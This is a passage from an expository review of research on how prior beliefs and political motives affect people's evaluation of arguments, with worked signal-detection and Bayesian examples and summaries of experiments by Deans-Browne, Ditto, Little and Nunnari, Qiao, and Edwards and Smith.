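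All three experiments used participants from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. In the first, participants rated good arguments higher than bad ones, but whether they agreed with the argument had roughly three times as much effect on their ratings. They had stated their beliefs first, which might have led them to think those beliefs were supposed to count, so in the second experiment half the participants rated the arguments before stating their beliefs. The order made no apparent difference, and the main results held in a sample with noticeably less education.

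The third experiment had nearly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and used two kinds of bad argument. Some relied on an authority's opinion, while others were inconsistent, mixing evidence for their conclusion with evidence against it. On each topic, the left-leaning and right-leaning versions of the inconsistent argument contained essentially the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions. Participants gave higher ratings to the version that matched their own political leaning.

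In the other comparisons, the arguments for and against a claim are normally different texts, and one side may have better evidence. If most participants also believe that side, some of the apparent effect of belief is really an effect of quality. Climate change is a plausible example, since the best case that humans cause it is much stronger than the best case that they do not. In this check, both sides read nearly the same sentences, so better evidence on one side cannot explain the difference.

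#### How much larger is the effect of belief?

In *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024) analysed data from 152 Americans, who rated their beliefs on a seven-point scale and the quality of eight 75-word arguments on a six-point scale. The authority-based argument for legal abortion relied mainly on President Biden's support. The inconsistent one began by calling abortions safe procedures that protect lives, then objected that abortion treats human lives as disposable, and finally appealed to women's bodily autonomy.

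Participants rated good arguments 0.79 points higher than inconsistent ones and 1.45 points higher than authority-based ones. Each step on the belief scale towards agreement with an argument raised its rating by about 0.325 points. The scale has six steps from end to end, so belief could change a rating by up to about 1.95 points, a third more than the largest effect of quality.

The ratio depends a lot on which differences we compare. The 1.95 points separate people who think a claim extremely true from people who think it extremely false. People one step either side of neutral would differ by only 0.65 points, less than the gap between good and inconsistent arguments. The size of the quality effect also depends on how bad the experimenters made the bad arguments. The full effect of belief is about 1.3 times the gap between good and authority-based arguments, but about 2.5 times the gap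 between good and inconsistent ones. If the bad arguments were bad enough, quality might matter more than belief. So the finding that belief outweighs quality applies to strong beliefs and to flaws of roughly this severity.

Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues found this result again with the same materials among 112 people in a 2025 study of memory, *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation*. Singmann and Deans-Browne worked on all of these studies, so none is an independent replication. But Stanovich and West found a similar pattern in 1997 with a different test, in which eight philosophy experts confirmed how strong the arguments were. Deans-Browne and colleagues report that, in that study, people's beliefs predicted their ratings better than the quality of the arguments did.

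### Separating discrimination from response bias

Two readers can equally favour arguments for what they already believe but differ in how well they recognise good arguments. Signal detection theory distinguishes this preference from this ability. It assumes that a reader accepts an argument when it seems stronger than some threshold. Discrimination is how well the reader tells sound arguments from unsound ones. Response bias is the reader's general readiness to accept arguments, which depends on where the threshold lies.

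Wolfe and Kurby (2016), in *Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness*, explain how to calculate both from two proportions. The hit rate, H, is the proportion of sound arguments that a reader accepts. The false alarm rate, F, is the proportion of unsound arguments that the reader accepts. The measures are:

- discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- response bias: C = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

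The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(40%) is −0.25. A d′ of zero means the reader is guessing, and higher values mean better discrimination. A lower C means the reader is more willing to accept arguments.

Suppose a reader judges 100 sound and 100 unsound arguments on each side of an issue. The first row of the table shows results for the congenial arguments, and the other two show possible results for the uncongenial ones. The first two rows use acceptance rates from Wolfe and Kurby's illustration.

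| Arguments | Sound ones accepted | Unsound ones accepted | d′ | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congenial | 80 | 40 | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| Uncongenial, same discrimination | 60 | 20 | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| Uncongenial, better discrimination | 70 | 10 | 1.81 | 0.38 |

In the second row, the reader accepts 20 fewer sound arguments and 20 fewer unsound ones than in the first, so the reader has become stricter but no better at telling sound arguments from unsound ones. In the third row, the reader rejects 30 more of the unsound arguments but only 10 more of the sound ones, so the reader has become both stricter and better at telling them apart.

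Selective scrutiny predicts roughly the pattern in the third row. If people barely check arguments that support their views, they should accept many unsound ones, and if they carefully check arguments that oppose their views, they should catch more of the flaws. Wolfe and Kurby trace this prediction to research on motivated reasoning, including Edwards and Smith (1996).

### Does belief change how well people discriminate?

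For one-sentence arguments, Wolfe and Kurby found that it does not. Their participants were students who strongly believed or disbelieved two claims, that spanking is an effective way to discipline children and that television violence causes real violence. The students read 20 arguments on each topic and decided whether the reason given in each argument supported its claim. One unsound argument said that television violence does not cause real violence because violent programmes contain mostly males.

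In the first experiment, 40 students told good arguments from bad ones no better when the arguments were uncongenial than when they were congenial. Their response bias did differ, as they were readier to accept arguments for claims they believed. A second experiment with 118 students gave much the same result. It also included students with neutral views, who discriminated no better than the others, although they might have been expected to think more clearly about the arguments.

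Deans-Browne and colleagues also found that belief raised ratings by about the same amount whether an argument was good, inconsistent or authority-based. This fits a simple account in which readers add a fixed bonus for agreement, but support for that account depends partly on the method of analysis. In a 2023 conference abstract, *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*, Deans-Browne and Singmann analysed one set of ratings in two ways. When they treated the six-point ratings as an ordinary numerical scale, they found no sign that belief changed the gap between good and bad arguments. When they reduced the ratings to two categories and used signal detection, discrimination improved with the strength of participants' beliefs, a result that selective scrutiny does not predict.

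The syllogism experiments seem to support a change in discrimination, since validity mattered more when conclusions were unbelievable. The acceptance rates from Evans and colleagues' second experiment give a d′ of 0.67 for believable conclusions and 1.43 for unbelievable ones. But the formula for d′ assumes that valid arguments vary in apparent strength as much as invalid ones do. If valid arguments varied about twice as much, a reader whose ability to discriminate stayed the same could produce all four acceptance rates just by lowering the threshold for believable conclusions.

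Researchers can test that assumption by asking people how confident they are in each answer, which shows how hits and false alarms rise together as the threshold for saying "valid" falls. Dube, Rotello and Heit did this in 2010 and concluded that the usual analysis of acceptance rates was inappropriate and that believable conclusions only made people more willing to say "valid". *The neural correlates of belief bias*, a later brain-imaging paper, recounts these conclusions. If they are right, the pattern that inspired the idea of selective scrutiny may be an artefact of how researchers measured it.

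Later results are mixed. *The SDT model of belief bias* (Trippas, Handley and Verde) found that believability affected accuracy for complex syllogisms but not for simple ones. In two experiments, *Belief bias is response bias* (Stephens, Dunn and Hayes, 2019) found that belief changed people's threshold for accepting an argument but not their ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones. Belief may therefore affect the quality of reasoning only when an argument is hard enough to need prolonged thought. If so, results from one-sentence arguments may not generalise to long ones.

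Readers who think carefully can still show a pure response bias. Scrutiny improves discrimination only if it reveals more flaws in bad arguments than in good ones. Someone who works hard to refute every uncongenial argument may find objections to all of them and so reject more arguments, sound and unsound alike. This would raise c without changing d′. The heavy caffeine drinkers in Sherman and Kunda's experiment showed a similar pattern, since they were harsher overall but still discerning. The signal detection results are evidence against the idea that people think little about congenial arguments and reason well about the rest, but they don't rule out biased elaboration in which people think equally hard about both.

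A shift in acceptance can have two causes. Readers may apply a stricter standard to arguments they disagree with, or those arguments may actually seem weaker to them, perhaps because more objections come to mind. The conference paper *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias* treats these as rival explanations. Stephens and colleagues favour the first explanation for syllogisms. For political arguments, where readers can draw on far more knowledge, the second seems at least as plausible.

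### The average size of partisan bias

Many more experimenters have varied only whether information suits the reader's politics. In *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2018) combined 51 such studies, which had a total of 18,815 American participants. They included only studies in which the congenial and uncongenial information was closely matched, as in Lord and colleagues' experiment. They excluded Taber and Lodge's work because its essays differed substantially between the two sides.

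The average correlation between the congeniality of information and people's evaluation of it was 0.245 (95% confidence interval 0.208 to 0.280), so congeniality accounted for about 6% of the variation in evaluations. The bias was about the same size in liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255).

The average is much less informative than its narrow confidence interval suggests. Ditto and colleagues estimate that true effects range across studies from almost nothing (0.003) to fairly large (0.486), and none of the features they examined, such as the topic or the type of sample, explained the variation. The effect in Lord and colleagues' 1979 experiment, 0.643, is well above this range. Published studies had an average effect of 0.266, nearly twice the 0.139 in the nine unpublished ones, although two other checks for publication bias found no evidence of it.

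Ditto and colleagues reason that an unbiased person should evaluate two pieces of information equally if they differ only in which side they favour. The main criticism is that people with different expectations can reasonably evaluate the same information differently. Ditto and colleagues accept that this explanation is very hard to rule out, but they tried to make it less plausible by excluding studies that measured only general attitudes, since a change in attitude could be a sensible response to evidence.

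The criticism is strongest for the 27 studies that varied the source of the information. In one, by Cohen in 2003, Democrats and Republicans viewed the same welfare policy more favourably when they believed their own party in Congress supported it. A party's support for a policy is relevant evidence of whether the policy is likely to suit a voter. Only 16 of the 51 studies used scientific information. Most of the others asked people to judge policies or politicians' behaviour, which is quite different from judging an argument.

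### Debates outside the laboratory

Durmus and Cardie (2018), in *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, looked for the same influence in public online debates. Computer scientists had found that the language debaters use helps predict whether they change readers' minds. Durmus and Cardie also considered readers' political and religious ideology, and found that it mattered more than language.

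These readers were following real debates, whereas the people in the experiments were rating paragraphs written by researchers. But nobody assigned readers to debates or varied the quality of the arguments. Language use is also a poor measure of argument quality, since a debater can word a bad argument well. Ideology may reflect values, knowledge and group loyalty as well as beliefs about the question being debated. The result therefore supports the experiments' finding that what readers bring to an argument matters, but we cannot tell from it how much weight readers gave to the argument's merits.

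## When rating congenial arguments higher is reasonable

A reader who rates congenial arguments higher may be reasoning in line with probability theory. When a belief is well founded, a study that contradicts it is more likely to contain a mistake than one that agrees with it, so a careful reader should trust it less. This could justify much of the gap in ratings that Lord and colleagues found. The same reasoning makes motivated reasoning hard to detect, because a reader who only wishes a claim were true can respond to evidence exactly like a reader with good grounds for believing it.

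### Doubting the source of a surprising result

If a bathroom scale shows that you have lost ten kilograms overnight, you will probably conclude that the scale is broken. Scales rarely break, but losing that much weight overnight is even rarer.

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a person should revise a belief after seeing new evidence. For a claim C and some evidence E, it is:

P(C | E) = P(E | C) × P(C) / P(E)

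Here P(C) is the prior, the probability someone assigns to the claim before seeing the evidence, and P(C | E) is the probability they should assign to it afterwards. P(E | C) is how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true. P(E) is how likely the evidence is overall, allowing for the chance that the claim is false.

Suppose a reader gives a claim a probability of 0.9 and then learns the result of a study. The reader thinks there is a 0.8 chance that the study is reliable. A reliable study gives the right answer, while an unreliable one reports for or against the claim at random.

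If a reader thinks a claim has a 0.9 chance of being true and a study of it has a 0.8 chance of being reliable, the reader should trust the study more when it supports the claim. This assumes that a reliable study always reports the truth and an unreliable one is equally likely to report either way. The probability of a report for the claim is 0.82, with 0.72 from a reliable study (0.8 × 0.9) and 0.10 from an unreliable one (0.2 × 0.5). After such a report, the probability that the study is reliable is 0.72 / 0.82 = 0.88. The probability of a report against the claim is 0.18, with 0.08 from a reliable study (0.8 × 0.1) and 0.10 from an unreliable one. After that report, the probability that the study is reliable is only 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44. The reader applies the same standard to both reports and considers the study twice as likely to be reliable when its report is congenial.

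The report against the claim should still move the reader from confident to undecided, even though the reader thinks the study is probably unreliable. Only an unreliable study can report against a true claim, so the probability of such a report would be 0.1 if the claim were true. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the claim falls from 0.9 to 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.18 = 0.5.

The table adds an opponent, who starts by giving the claim a probability of 0.1.

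| | Supporter | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the claim beforehand | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Chance the study is reliable, after a report for the claim | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Chance the study is reliable, after a report against it | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Belief after a report for the claim | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Belief after a report against it | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Belief after one report of each kind | 0.90 | 0.10 |

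Guess and Coppock's participants behaved roughly like this when they marked down uncongenial studies and still moved towards them.

Someone who has seen both reports has even more reason to rate the studies differently, because contradictory studies cannot both be reliable. The supporter should now put the probability of being reliable at 0.80 for the congenial study and only 0.09 for the other. So the ratings can differ greatly even if the supporter's beliefs have not changed at all.

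### How much an argument should change a belief

In *Argument Quality in Real World Argumentation*, Hahn (2020) describes a Bayesian account of argument strength that she developed with fellow psychologist Mike Oaksford. On this account, an argument is strong if it would greatly change the beliefs of a fully rational person. An argument's strength depends on its diagnosticity, or how much more likely the stated reason would be if the conclusion were true than if it were false.

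Hahn's example is the argument that a drug is safe because clinical trials have found no side effects. If nobody has run any trials, the argument is worthless, because no trial would have found side effects even if the drug were unsafe. Suppose instead that a safe drug never causes side effects in a trial and an unsafe drug causes them in half of trials. One clean trial is then twice as likely if the drug is safe, and ten clean trials are 1,024 times as likely. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" has the same form as the drug argument, but it is weak because we would expect nobody to have disproved ghosts even if there were none.

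Since a strong argument can barely move someone who is already convinced, Hahn recommends comparing arguments from the same starting belief, or using a measure that leaves the starting belief out. One such measure is the likelihood ratio, which is P(E | C) divided by the probability of the evidence if the claim is false. Bayes' rule then becomes:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

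In the example, the supporter starts by giving the claim a probability of 0.9, which is odds of 9:1. A report for the claim has a probability of 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false, so its likelihood ratio is 9, and it raises the supporter's odds to 81:1. A report against the claim divides the starting odds by 9, which leaves the supporter at even odds.

The opponent should multiply and divide by the same 9. The two readers disagree about which study is probably sound, but they should agree on how strongly each result counts for or against the claim. So whether a gap in ratings is reasonable depends on what the experimenter asked people to rate.

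Unlike the usual measure of argument strength in persuasion research, the Bayesian standard does not depend on what people find convincing, though they can still disagree about the probabilities they use. Like logic, it tests whether beliefs are consistent with each other but cannot establish that the starting beliefs are true. Someone who gives a claim a probability of 0.9 for no good reason can still do the whole calculation correctly.

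### Where the excuse runs out

The Bayesian account can justify rating a study's methods lower when its result is surprising, even if the report describes the same methods as a study with an expected result. How much lower depends on how confident the reader was beforehand and how often they believe such studies go wrong. Researchers therefore cannot tell whether a large gap in ratings is too large without measuring those beliefs.

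Polarisation from balanced evidence is harder to justify. In the example, both readers keep the beliefs they started with, however far apart those were. This assumes that they agree on how likely each result would be if the claim were true or false. Benoît and Dubra argue that polarisation can be rational when people's other knowledge leads them to interpret the same evidence differently.

A reader can also go wrong by using a belief twice. The 0.44 for the uncongenial study already reflects the reader's confidence in the claim. If the supporter treats it as an independent estimate of the study's reliability and updates from 0.9, belief in the claim falls only to 0.78, when it should fall to 0.5. If the supporter does this with both studies, one report of each kind raises belief from 0.9 to 0.98. The same mistake lowers the opponent's belief from 0.1 to 0.02, so the two polarise. The mistake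 may be hard to notice because each step seems sensible.

The account also does not justify judging whether a conclusion follows by whether it is true, after an experimenter has said not to. The instructions Evans and colleagues gave for their syllogisms left no source to doubt, so the believability of the conclusion was irrelevant. Everyday political arguments are less clear-cut, because someone rating an argument's quality may reasonably mark it down for a premise that seems false, and opponents of a conclusion will often reject more of the premises than supporters do.

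Hyland and Albarracin (2025), in *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, defend stubbornness on different grounds. Changing one's mind takes effort and can lose a person friends or status. In their model, an agent weighs the usefulness of a belief against a penalty for moving to it, which grows with the distance between the old and new beliefs. Their simulated agents showed confirmation bias and polarisation. The model has not yet been tested on human data, and the defence it offers is a practical one. For example, a politician may be wise to keep a belief that her party demands, even though the demand gives her no reason to think the belief true.

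### Why wishes and priors look alike

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, apply the Bayesian objection to the two standard experiments on political bias. In an outcome-switching experiment, people read about the same methods leading to either a congenial or an uncongenial result. In a party-cue experiment, they read the same information endorsed by either their own side or the other.

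Both kinds of experiment use random assignment, so researchers can normally conclude that the treatment caused the difference. But to conclude that political motivation caused it, they must assume that the treatment changed nothing else that affects people's judgements. Tappin and colleagues argue that this assumption often fails. Switching the result changes how surprising it is as well as how welcome it is. When the party is switched, people may want to agree more or less, but they are also hearing from politicians whose judgement they trust more or less. Researchers can therefore tell that the switch mattered, but not why. Psychologists had known about the problem for decades, and Jonathan Koehler raised it in 1993 when discussing how scientists judge evidence.

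The problem extends beyond these two designs. According to *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* (Little, 2021), every motivated person in a standard model of motivated belief has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", an imaginary unmotivated person who would hold the same beliefs whatever evidence they both saw.

For instance, suppose one person has good grounds for giving a claim a probability of 0.9. Another has grounds for only 0.5, but wants the claim to be true, and this wish multiplies the odds by 9. Both say 0.9. After reading a report against the claim, both say 0.5, and they will still agree however many more reports they read. An experimenter who sees only their answers cannot tell which one is wishful. Little concludes that comparing how people with different loyalties or priors respond to information has no value for detecting motivated reasoning.

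In their 2019 review, *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, James Druckman and Mary McGrath conclude that the evidence on climate opinion fits two theories equally well. One is that people reject facts they dislike, and the other is that they want the truth but disagree about which sources are credible.

### Testing whether order matters

One way around the problem is to change the order in which people learn things. A Bayesian multiplies the odds by one number for each piece of information, so the order doesn't affect the result. The supporter in the example goes from 0.90 to 0.99 and back to 0.90 if the congenial study comes first, and from 0.90 to 0.50 and back to 0.90 if it comes second. This holds even if one piece of information changes the meaning of another, since a Bayesian reinterprets earlier information in light of what comes later.

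A motivated reader may not be able to do this. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, suppose that people are more likely to take in information when they know it helps their side. They cannot filter information this way until they know which side it helps, and they cannot easily recover information they never took in. Information that gives people a motive should therefore have a larger effect when it comes first.

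#### Party endorsements

In their first experiment, 1,500 American Democrats and Republicans each considered six real proposals from recent state ballots, including one to bring ranked-choice voting to Colorado. Every proposal had supporters and opponents among politicians from both parties, so Little and Nunnari could show either Democratic supporters and Republican opponents or the reverse without deceiving anyone. Participants also read a short passage for or against the proposal. Some saw the politicians first, and others the passage. Participants said how likely they were to vote for the proposal before and after.

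The experiment reproduced several familiar signs of bias, but a Bayesian who trusts their own judgement and their own party would behave in the same way. Participants rated a passage about 10 points higher out of 100 when it agreed with their initial opinion. They were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for a proposal when their own party supported it and the other opposed it than when the parties' positions were reversed. A passage in favour of the proposal, rather than against it, raised their chance of voting for it by only 5.5 percentage points.

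Endorsements had a 0.8-point smaller effect when they came first, a difference indistinguishable from zero. The estimate is precise enough to rule out that putting them first increased their effect by much more than 1 point. Participants were also no better at remembering passages that matched an endorsement they had already seen.

#### Arguing for an assigned side

In the second experiment, another 1,500 people each wrote about three of the proposals, arguing for or against each one as Little and Nunnari assigned. They could win a bonus if their argument was more persuasive than another participant's. Everyone read four short pieces of information about each proposal, but some learned their side before reading and others afterwards.

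This time it mattered whether people learned their side before or after reading. Among those who learned it after, people who argued for a proposal became about 7 points more likely to vote for it than people who argued against it. The difference was nearly 12 points among those who knew their side from the start. The assignment was random and gave no information about the merits of the proposal, so a Bayesian had no reason to change their vote because of it, let alone to change it more when they learned it early.

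Little and Nunnari also asked for people's opinions after each piece of information. Between the first and fourth pieces, those who knew they would argue for the proposal moved about 2 points towards it relative to those who knew they would argue against it. This shift is roughly half of the order effect, and it would be expected from biased elaboration, since both groups read the same mixture of information. The rest may have arisen because people who knew their side early tended to move towards it twice, once when they learned it and again when they wrote their argument. The others learned their side and wrote at nearly the same time, and seemed to move only once.

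The analysis of opinions during reading was exploratory, and the planned memory test found no significant advantage for information that supported the assigned side. However, people who knew their side in advance were slightly more likely to use supporting information in their arguments, which also suggests that they read with their task in mind.

Order can also matter because people tend to remember the first and last items in a series best, and because someone who uses a belief twice can reach a different conclusion when the order changes. The experiments are more informative together than alone, because the same kind of test, on some of the same proposals, showed no bias from party labels but a clear bias from having to argue a case.

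### Averaging explanations or choosing one

The calculation with the unreliable study assumes that the reader gives weight to two explanations, that the study is reliable and that it reports at random. Some people may instead choose the explanation that fits best and forget the other.

The supporter gives the claim a probability of 0.9. From their point of view, a reliable study would report against it with a probability of 0.1, and a random one with a probability of 0.5. If the study does report against the claim, a supporter who simply adopts whichever explanation fits better will call the study worthless and stay at 0.9. If it reports for the claim, the reliable study fits better, by 0.9 to 0.5, so the same supporter will accept the result completely. They therefore take congenial evidence at face value and ignore the rest, even if they have no preference about whether the claim is true.

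Qiao (2026), in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, tested whether people reason this way and whether wishes affect them more if they do. The experiment used urns of coloured balls so that people's beliefs could be compared with a correct answer. Each of two carts held an Urn X and an Urn Y. A computer chose X or Y with known chances, chose a cart with equal probability, and drew a ball from the selected urn. The 193 student participants saw only the ball's colour and reported how likely it was that the urn was an X.

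In one problem, X and Y were equally likely to begin with, and the urns contained these proportions of purple balls.

| | Urn X | Urn Y | Chance of drawing purple | Chance of X after a purple ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cart A** | 70% | 25% | 47.5% | 74% |
| **Cart B** | 35% | 85% | 60% | 29% |

A purple ball suggests X if it came from cart A and Y if it came from cart B. A Bayesian weights the two answers by how well each cart explains the ball and reports 49%. Someone who adopts the best-fitting explanation assumes the ball came from cart B and reports 29%.

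Each participant answered 27 such questions when X and Y paid the same, and 27 when X paid an extra 20 tokens, worth about 13 cents. They could also win a larger prize for accurate guesses. Participants couldn't affect which urn the computer chose, so the extra money gave them a reason to hope for X but not to expect it.

Qiao classified the 193 participants by their answers to the equal-pay questions. Of these, 132 behaved most like Bayesians, 33 mostly adopted the best-fitting explanation, and 28 stayed close to the initial chances. When X paid more, the Bayesians' belief in X rose by 0.5 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero, while the best-fit group's rose by 8.4 points.

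In Qiao's theory, a wish gives extra weight to the state a person prefers, which can make one explanation seem to fit better than another. In the problem above, a wish that made X count about 1.7 times as heavily as Y would raise a Bayesian's belief in X from 49% to 62%. At about the same weight, someone who chooses only one explanation would start to find cart A the better one, and their belief in X would jump from 41% to 83%. They could reach the answer they wanted while sincerely trying to find the best explanation of the evidence.

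The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the difference between the groups. In that problem, seven participants began very close to the best-fit answers, and six of them jumped towards the answers implied by the other cart when X paid more. But the theory also predicts larger effects when the two carts fit almost equally well, and Qiao found only a statistically insignificant tendency in that direction. Participants were not asked which cart they had in mind.

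The size of the best-fit group also depends on the analysis. When Qiao allowed some groups to make larger errors than others, the number of best-fit participants rose from 33 to 63, and the effect of the payment on them fell to 4.9 points, still well above the 0.1 points for the Bayesians. The exact figures may not apply elsewhere, because the participants were students at one university, the stakes were a few cents, and no political loyalty was involved. Still, the result suggests that a small average effect, 1.7 points here, can conceal a minority whose wishes affect their judgement considerably.

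### The reply from defenders of motivated reasoning

If wishful people resemble Bayesians with different priors, behaviour that fits Bayes' rule does not rule out wishful thinking. The prior may itself come from years of it. Little and Nunnari accept that their test, like almost any other, would miss a motive that affects only people's priors. They consider such a motive less harmful in the long run, because people who keep taking in evidence should eventually agree, whatever they believed at the start.

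Some experiments leave little room for the Bayesian explanation. Qiao and Little and Nunnari both describe one by the economist Michael Thaler. Participants answered politically charged factual questions with a number that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message that the true answer was higher or lower than theirs. The message came from a source that was either always right or always wrong, and participants judged which. Since they considered both directions equally likely, they had no reason to find either message more believable, but they put more trust in messages that favoured their own party. This is good evidence that wishes can affect trust in a source, although the messages contained no arguments to elaborate on.

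Defenders also distinguish motivated reasoning from the defence of existing beliefs. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm* connects political reasoning to people's ties to groups that share their values. Loyalty to such a group can affect judgement on a new issue, where people have no established belief to protect. A sceptic can answer that people have relevant expectations even about new issues. Someone who has often seen regulators exaggerate risks has some reason to doubt their warning about a new one.

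A more direct approach is to hide the result. *Of preferences and priors*, by Jared Celniker and Peter Ditto, reports four studies with a total of 4,010 participants. Some participants evaluated politically relevant research without knowing its result, while others knew it. Political preferences about the result cannot have influenced the blind ratings, so these serve as a benchmark. Celniker's related dissertation, *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases* (2022), presents blinding as a remedy for bias as well as a test for it. But a Bayesian would also change their rating of a study after learning its result. Researchers therefore can't attribute a difference between blind and unblinded ratings to a motive unless they separate what people prefer from what they expect.

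Finally, people in Little and Nunnari's first experiment may not have cared enough about the topics to defend their views, which is the same objection that Velez and Liu set out to meet. The experiment had to use proposals that neither party was already identified with, which ruled out topics such as abortion. Party endorsements might have distorted how people read arguments about abortion, but few people would have believed that the parties' positions on it were open to doubt.

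Merola argues in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that a successful test has to manipulate the motive, and that nobody had yet done this cleanly for political beliefs. Qiao did it for beliefs about coloured balls by paying participants, and Little and Nunnari did it for little-known ballot proposals by assigning participants a side. It is much harder to give someone a new reason to want a political belief they have held for years, and even harder to do it without also giving them a reason to think it true.

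## Reading times, listed thoughts and memory while people judge arguments

A wishful reader and an unbiased reader with different priors can give the same rating, so some researchers have studied how people reach their ratings by timing their reading, asking them to write down their thoughts and testing what they remember. People with strong views usually take longer over arguments against those views and write more objections to them. This suggests that they work harder to refute those arguments, but it is much less clear that the objections they write down cause their low ratings.

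### What each measure records

Suppose two people rate the same argument 3 out of 7. One read it in six seconds and thought of nothing in particular, while the other spent twenty seconds and came up with four objections. Their ratings are identical, although only the second person elaborated.

In self-paced reading, people press a key to move from one screen to the next, and the computer records how long they spend on each. A long reading time suggests effort, but it does not show, for example, whether the reader is looking for flaws or is just puzzled by an unfamiliar point.

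Thought listing, the method in the bus example, does show whether people's thoughts support or oppose the argument. Judges who do not know the participants' opinions sort the thoughts into these two groups. In a master's thesis, Lindenberger (2025) classes thought listing as an objective measure of elaboration, unlike asking people how much they thought. But the list is still the person's own account, and people usually write it after they have made their judgement.

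In a recognition memory test, people see a series of statements and say which ones they read earlier. If they recognise the old statements, they must have taken them in. If they also "recognise" statements that were not in the text, they may be confusing the text with their own knowledge.

### The disconfirmation model

In 1996 Edwards and Smith, in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, turned Lord and colleagues' idea of selective scrutiny into a model with four steps:

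1. Reading an argument automatically brings related material to mind, including the reader's own beliefs about the issue.
2. If the argument conflicts with those beliefs, the reader deliberately searches memory for material that would undermine it. If it agrees with them, the reader skips the search.
3. The search takes in stored beliefs and arguments that count against the premises or the conclusion.
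4. The reader combines the results with any other considerations, some of which may be unbiased, and judges how strong the argument is.

One of the arguments was that the death penalty should be abolished because innocent people might be sentenced to death. On this model, an opponent of the death penalty reads the argument, agrees and rates it. A supporter stops to look for a reply, perhaps that courts hear appeals, and the argument then seems weaker. The opponent might have thought of the same reply if they had looked for one.

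Edwards and Smith leave open why people search. People might want to protect a belief, or they might want to be right and suspect a mistake. Evidence for the model therefore doesn't necessarily show that people have a directional goal.

They compared the model with two rival accounts. In the first, people have mostly stored facts that favour their own side, so any argument on the issue brings those facts to mind. Petty and Cacioppo would call this an ability bias. In the second, Kunda's, people search memory for support for the conclusion they prefer, whichever argument they have just read. A supporter of the death penalty would look for evidence that it deters murder after reading either side. All three accounts predict that people will mostly think of points that favour their own view, but they differ on how long people will spend on an argument and how many thoughts they will have.

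| | Disconfirmation model | One-sided stored knowledge | Kunda's directed memory search |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time spent on the argument** | Longer if uncongenial | No clear prediction | Equal |
| **Number of thoughts** | More if uncongenial | Equal | Equal |
| **Direction of thoughts** | Mostly towards the reader's own view | Mostly towards the reader's own view | Mostly towards the reader's own view |

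Edwards and Smith themselves made the predictions they attribute to the rival theories. A defender of Kunda could reply that people search for longer when an argument threatens a conclusion they want, which Chaiken's model already allows for. Unequal effort would therefore be evidence against the idea that people always search for the same length of time, but not against motivated reasoning in general.

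### Fourteen short arguments

In their first experiment, Edwards and Smith tested 54 students at the University of Michigan who had given their opinions four to six weeks earlier. They used seven issues that divided students about evenly and on which both sides claimed to know about the same amount. Each issue had one argument for and one against, each with a single premise and a conclusion. They told students to judge only how far the conclusion followed from the premise, not whether it was true.

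On five of the seven issues, students with clear views rated arguments that opposed their view about half as strong as arguments that supported it. On the same five issues, they spent significantly longer reading the opposing arguments. Students took an average of about 12 seconds to read an argument, not counting the time spent choosing a rating.

After rating all fourteen arguments, students saw one conclusion from each issue and had three minutes to list their thoughts about it. On the same five issues, they listed more thoughts about conclusions they disagreed with, but the difference was statistically significant on only three. On all five issues, students who disagreed with a conclusion wrote significantly more refutations of it than students who agreed, and typically at least twice as many refutations as supporting points.

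The two exceptions were whether murderers under 16 should face the death penalty and whether police should check drivers' blood alcohol at random. Edwards and Smith suggest that students knew and cared less about these issues. The students' ratings of their own knowledge are consistent with this explanation, although Edwards and Smith proposed it after seeing the results.

The reading times are weaker evidence than the ratings. When Edwards and Smith included students with moderate views, belief correlated with ratings in the expected direction for all fourteen arguments, and significantly for ten. For reading time, the correlation was in the expected direction for nine and significant for five. People may also read arguments that fit their beliefs faster because they have seen them before. Edwards and Smith tried to choose familiar arguments, and they point out that people who read for longer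 also listed more thoughts. But they did not measure familiarity, so it could explain part of the difference in reading time.

The extra thoughts conflict with both rival accounts, which predict equal numbers. However, students may have listed more thoughts because they felt that disagreement needs more explanation than agreement. Edwards and Smith reply that students had been told to rate arguments rather than accept or reject them, and gave their ratings before listing any thoughts. This is a good defence of the ratings and reading times, but not of the thought counts. The thought-listing page also showed only the conclusion, so the lists show how students responded to a position they rejected, which may differ from how they had examined the argument for it.

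### Strong feelings and repeated objections

In the first experiment, people with strong feelings also tended to say they knew more, so Edwards and Smith ran a second experiment to separate feeling from knowledge. They gave 212 Brown University students a factual test about the death penalty and invited back only those with middling scores. The final 85 participants all read the argument about innocent people, which fit the views of death penalty opponents and conflicted with those of supporters. Within each side, students with strong feelings did not hold noticeably more extreme beliefs than the others.

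Supporters of the death penalty rated the argument lower than opponents did and listed more thoughts, an average of 5.2 compared with 3.5. Supporters with strong feelings rated it lower and wrote more refutations than supporters with weaker feelings. Opponents with strong feelings did not list more supporting thoughts than other opponents. Biek and colleagues had also found that strong feeling made knowledgeable people more biased. But the study did not manipulate how strongly students felt, so something else about the more emotional students could explain the results.

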